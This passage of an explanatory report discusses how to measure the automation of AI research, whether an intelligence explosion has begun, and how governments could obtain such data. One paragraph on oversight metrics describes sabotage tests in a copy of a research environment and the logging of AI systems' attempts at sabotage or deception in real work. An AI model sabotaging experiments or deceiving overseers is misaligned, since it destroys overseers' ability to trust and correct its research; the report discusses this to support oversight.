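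A list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval would be easier to compile. Letting an AI system launch an expensive training run by itself would be clear evidence that a company had automated an important decision, regardless of what share of the code AI wrote.

Outsiders can more easily estimate the number of researchers at a company, from sources such as LinkedIn, but this number is a poor guide to how much of the research is automated. Until AI can do the whole job, it may make each researcher more valuable, so a company could keep hiring almost until full automation. Computing's share of the research budget is also ambiguous, because it would rise if AI systems replaced staff, but also if the same staff trained a larger model. The amount of computing the company used to run AI systems as researchers would be a more useful measure.

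The oversight metrics include the share of AI-produced code and analysis that is faulty, how serious the faults are and how long people take to find them. A company could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment, then count how many attempts its safeguards caught. It could record AI systems' attempts at sabotage or deception in real work too, though a rise in recorded attempts might mean that the systems had become less trustworthy or that the company had become better at catching them.

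Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful in combination. A company would have more reason for concern if it both used AI in more of its high-stakes decisions and found more faults in AI's work than if it saw only one of these changes. They also want companies to compare safety research with other research, because AI may speed up safety research less if its success is harder to measure.

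### The data economists have requested

Cunningham and colleagues want data that would show how strong the feedback loop is. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing differ widely. Outsiders know little about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024, so they cannot easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training runs. A company could disclose its training compute without revealing its algorithms.

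Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r, the returns to research effort, depends on how a company divides its spending among people, data, experimental compute, and inference compute for AI researchers. Fast growth in an input lowers r more if the company spends more on that input. They found no data on spending on this inference compute, and such data could change their conclusions considerably.

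Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple in a year, while the compute for running AI researchers grows 100-fold. If AI researchers account for 2% of research spending, total inputs grow about 3.2-fold and r is 0.94. If they account for 20%, inputs grow sixfold and r is 0.61. For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 16% in the first case and about 25% in the second. The method assumes steady growth, so it would be less reliable if research sped up suddenly.

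Toner and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of advances by the fraction for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. But a simple count could mislead. Gundlach and colleagues traced more than 80% of the doublings in efficiency that they could explain to two advances. If AI had made all the others, it would have produced most of the advances but less than a fifth of that progress. Companies would therefore need to report how much each advance contributed as well as who or what produced it.

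### Eight indicators compared

The table compares how eight indicators would probably look if AI progress accelerated sharply and if the speed-up stayed modest or faded. The predictions follow from each side's arguments, though few people on either side have committed to them. "Early" and "late" are relative to full automation.

| What is measured | Early or late | If progress accelerates sharply | If the speed-up is modest or fades | Who can see it |
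|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of messy tasks AI can complete | Early | Keeps pace with clean tasks | Falls far behind clean tasks | Anyone who can test the model |
| Scores on ideation and leadership | Early, but perhaps only slightly | Rise soon after scores on experiments | Stay low despite high scores lower down | Mainly companies, which have realistic test material |
| Share of research that AI leads | Late | Approaches 100%, including major decisions | Levels off, or rises without faster progress | The company |
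| New tasks for human researchers | Late | Become rare | Keep appearing as AI takes over old ones | The company and its staff |
| Share of research budget spent on running AI researchers | Late | Keeps rising | Levels off as useful tasks run out | The company |
| Number of human researchers | Very late | May rise at first, then falls | Stays steady or grows | The company, and outsiders roughly |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency with compute held fixed | Late | Gets faster with each generation | Rises once, then steadies or falls | The company, and outsiders roughly |
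| Time between internal use and public release | Late | Lengthens | Stays short | The company |

Most of these indicators are signs of automation, and only the growth of algorithmic efficiency directly measures the pace of progress. That growth does not identify its cause. A company might improve its algorithms faster because it had hired better people or copied a rival. To attribute the acceleration to AI, the company would have to rule out such explanations or run an experiment.

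Deciding whether an acceleration can sustain itself requires data from several generations of models. Burtsev would measure how much a better AI system could raise research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system after testing and training, how long each cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

His model also shows that the threshold would be hard to notice. Suppose the reproduction number has just reached 1.1 and each development cycle takes six months. An extra gain then grows by at most 10% per cycle, so it takes more than three and a half years to double. Throughout that time, a self-sustaining acceleration could look like an ordinary run of good results.

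### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Several AI companies have safety policies under which automated AI research triggers stronger precautions. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits. For example, neither has set a limit that takes effect when AI leads 50% of its research.

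Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Even if the acceleration were measured precisely, it could exceed the threshold for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, or stay below it while AI was making a large difference.

According to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. By a rough calculation, the growth in compute adds about 10 points a year and the growth in efficiency about 7.

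| What happens in one year | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total | Pace compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual growth | 10 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| The company also raises final training runs from 10% to 50% of its research compute | 20 | 7 | 27 | 1.6 |
| It does that and copies a rival's method, which triples efficiency | 20 | 14 | 34 | 2 |
| AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast | 10 | 14 | 24 | 1.4 |
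| AI does the same, but training compute grows only 1.5-fold | 3 | 14 | 17 | 1 |

In the third case, the company doubles its pace of progress without help from AI. In the last, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but the index does not change. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.

The word "sustained" helps rule out one-time gains, such as those from reallocating chips or copying a rival's method. If growth doubled for one year and then returned to normal, the two-year average would be only 1.5 times the usual pace. But a company that waits two years to confirm an acceleration may find out too late. It would learn more, and sooner, by reporting gains from compute and algorithms separately.

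### How each side can explain away the evidence

Toner and colleagues doubt that better data would settle the dispute, because each side can use its assumptions to explain contrary evidence as temporary. They say two observers may disagree about whether the same evidence shows a lasting limit or room for a burst of progress.

Sceptics could accept METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, even though it seems to count against them. They could reply that AI has sped up only the easy half of the work and that, by Amdahl's law, the pace will rise no further until AI can do the rest. They could say the same after a fourfold acceleration, except that the remaining work would be a quarter of the total.

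If the share of research led by AI at a company rose from about a quarter to 80% while algorithms kept improving at their old pace, this would seem to be evidence against an explosion. But someone who expects one could reply, even if the share reached 95%, that the remaining work is holding back progress, which will jump once AI can do that work too.

Either reply could be correct, but neither specifies when its supporters should abandon their view. A result can still count against a view even if its supporters explain it afterwards. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and a particular result had a 60% chance of occurring if the first were true and a 20% chance if the second were. After seeing that result, they should be 75% confident in the first view, even if supporters of the second can explain it.

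Evidence does seem to change people's minds. METR's finding about Anthropic surprised forecasters whose predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and the superforecasters in METR's 2025 pilot study said in advance which result would raise their estimates. The CSET workshop's finding therefore applies most strongly to people who have not put numbers on their expectations.

### Evidence that would be harder to dismiss

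Experiments could separate the effects of labour and compute, which grow together in ordinary data. Economists have proposed randomised trials that give research teams different amounts of either.

The size of the variation would matter a lot. The table shows how much research effort increases when a team gets more labour but no more experimental compute, using the standard formula with equal weights.

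| | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 1.46 times the effort | 4.3 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers. This might not settle much, because managers could hardly tell 33% more progress from 46% more. A tenfold increase in researchers would produce much clearer differences. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people, but they could give it ten times as many AI agents. The agents would have to be good enough to stand in for researchers, or the result would reflect their weaknesses instead of a shortage of compute.

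A company could also give a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. This would show how much each gain in capability adds to productivity, which is the least certain link in the feedback loop. For a model five ECI points better than the last, the 15% threshold implies that research would become about twice as productive. The 9% estimate based on Anthropic's staff survey implies a gain of about 54%, and the lowest estimate from METR's survey of technical workers implies about 11%. These differences are large enough to detect, although a month may be too short to judge the quality of research, and teams might share the new model's results.

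Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose testing whether people are still needed by comparing teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If mixed teams kept beating AI-only teams on long, open-ended projects through several generations of models, it would be hard to argue that human researchers were about to become obsolete. If adding skilled people stopped helping, that would cast serious doubt on the argument that progress always creates new human work. The tasks would need to include choosing the research question, since AI is likely to do best when someone else has already defined it.

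Some observations would be persuasive even without an experiment. If algorithmic efficiency grew faster in each of several successive generations of AI while staff and compute stayed roughly constant, a one-off gain from easy tasks would be an unlikely explanation. If AI led nearly all research for two years, including choosing its direction, and efficiency still grew no faster than before, human bottlenecks could not explain the lack of acceleration. People who expected an explosion might still blame a shortage of compute, so the company would also need to report whether its AI researchers were waiting for compute to run experiments.

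### How governments and the public could get the data

Companies hold most of the important information. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, signs that one has begun, and the risk of losing oversight. They think strict requirements make most sense for companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some meaningful level of ability. They concede that the start of an explosion is hard to define precisely.

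Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. In the United States, companies could share data voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already works with them. If that failed, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry for national defence, or seek new powers.

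Another option is to publish only industry-wide averages, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest as a way to protect sensitive information. But averages could hide the acceleration that governments are looking for. If one of five companies were progressing ten times as fast as before and the other four had not sped up, the average company would be progressing 2.8 times as fast. Governments would therefore need figures for each company, even if the public saw only the average.

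Reports are also only as good as the company's own measurements. Chan and colleagues propose that independent evaluators test systems before internal use, or work inside companies to audit or supervise their research. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's data shows that outsiders can learn things they could not learn from public models, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. A permanent evaluator with a legal right to report to the government would be harder to silence and could notice changes between scheduled reports. Such evaluators would need to understand the research and be independent enough to criticise the company they worked in every day.

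Employees could reveal what formal reports leave out. Most whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but a company that secretly made its research ten times faster might not be breaking any law. Toner and colleagues therefore favour protections designed for employees of leading AI companies, like those in California's SB 53.

None of this would cover companies in countries that refuse to cooperate. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about automated research there. Those services would need people or access inside the companies, and if they had only fragments of information, they could mistake ordinary progress for an intelligence explosion.

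Compulsory disclosure could also lead companies to share less with governments informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements could lock in indicators that soon become outdated. They suggest using informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where possible.

This is a better reason to design legal duties carefully than to have none. A company can stop sharing information voluntarily at any time, and has most reason to do so when its research gives it a large lead. One compromise would be to require companies to report a few figures, such as training compute, how they divide research spending and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and to let a regulator update the list. Officials and researchers could continue to discuss informally what the figures mean.
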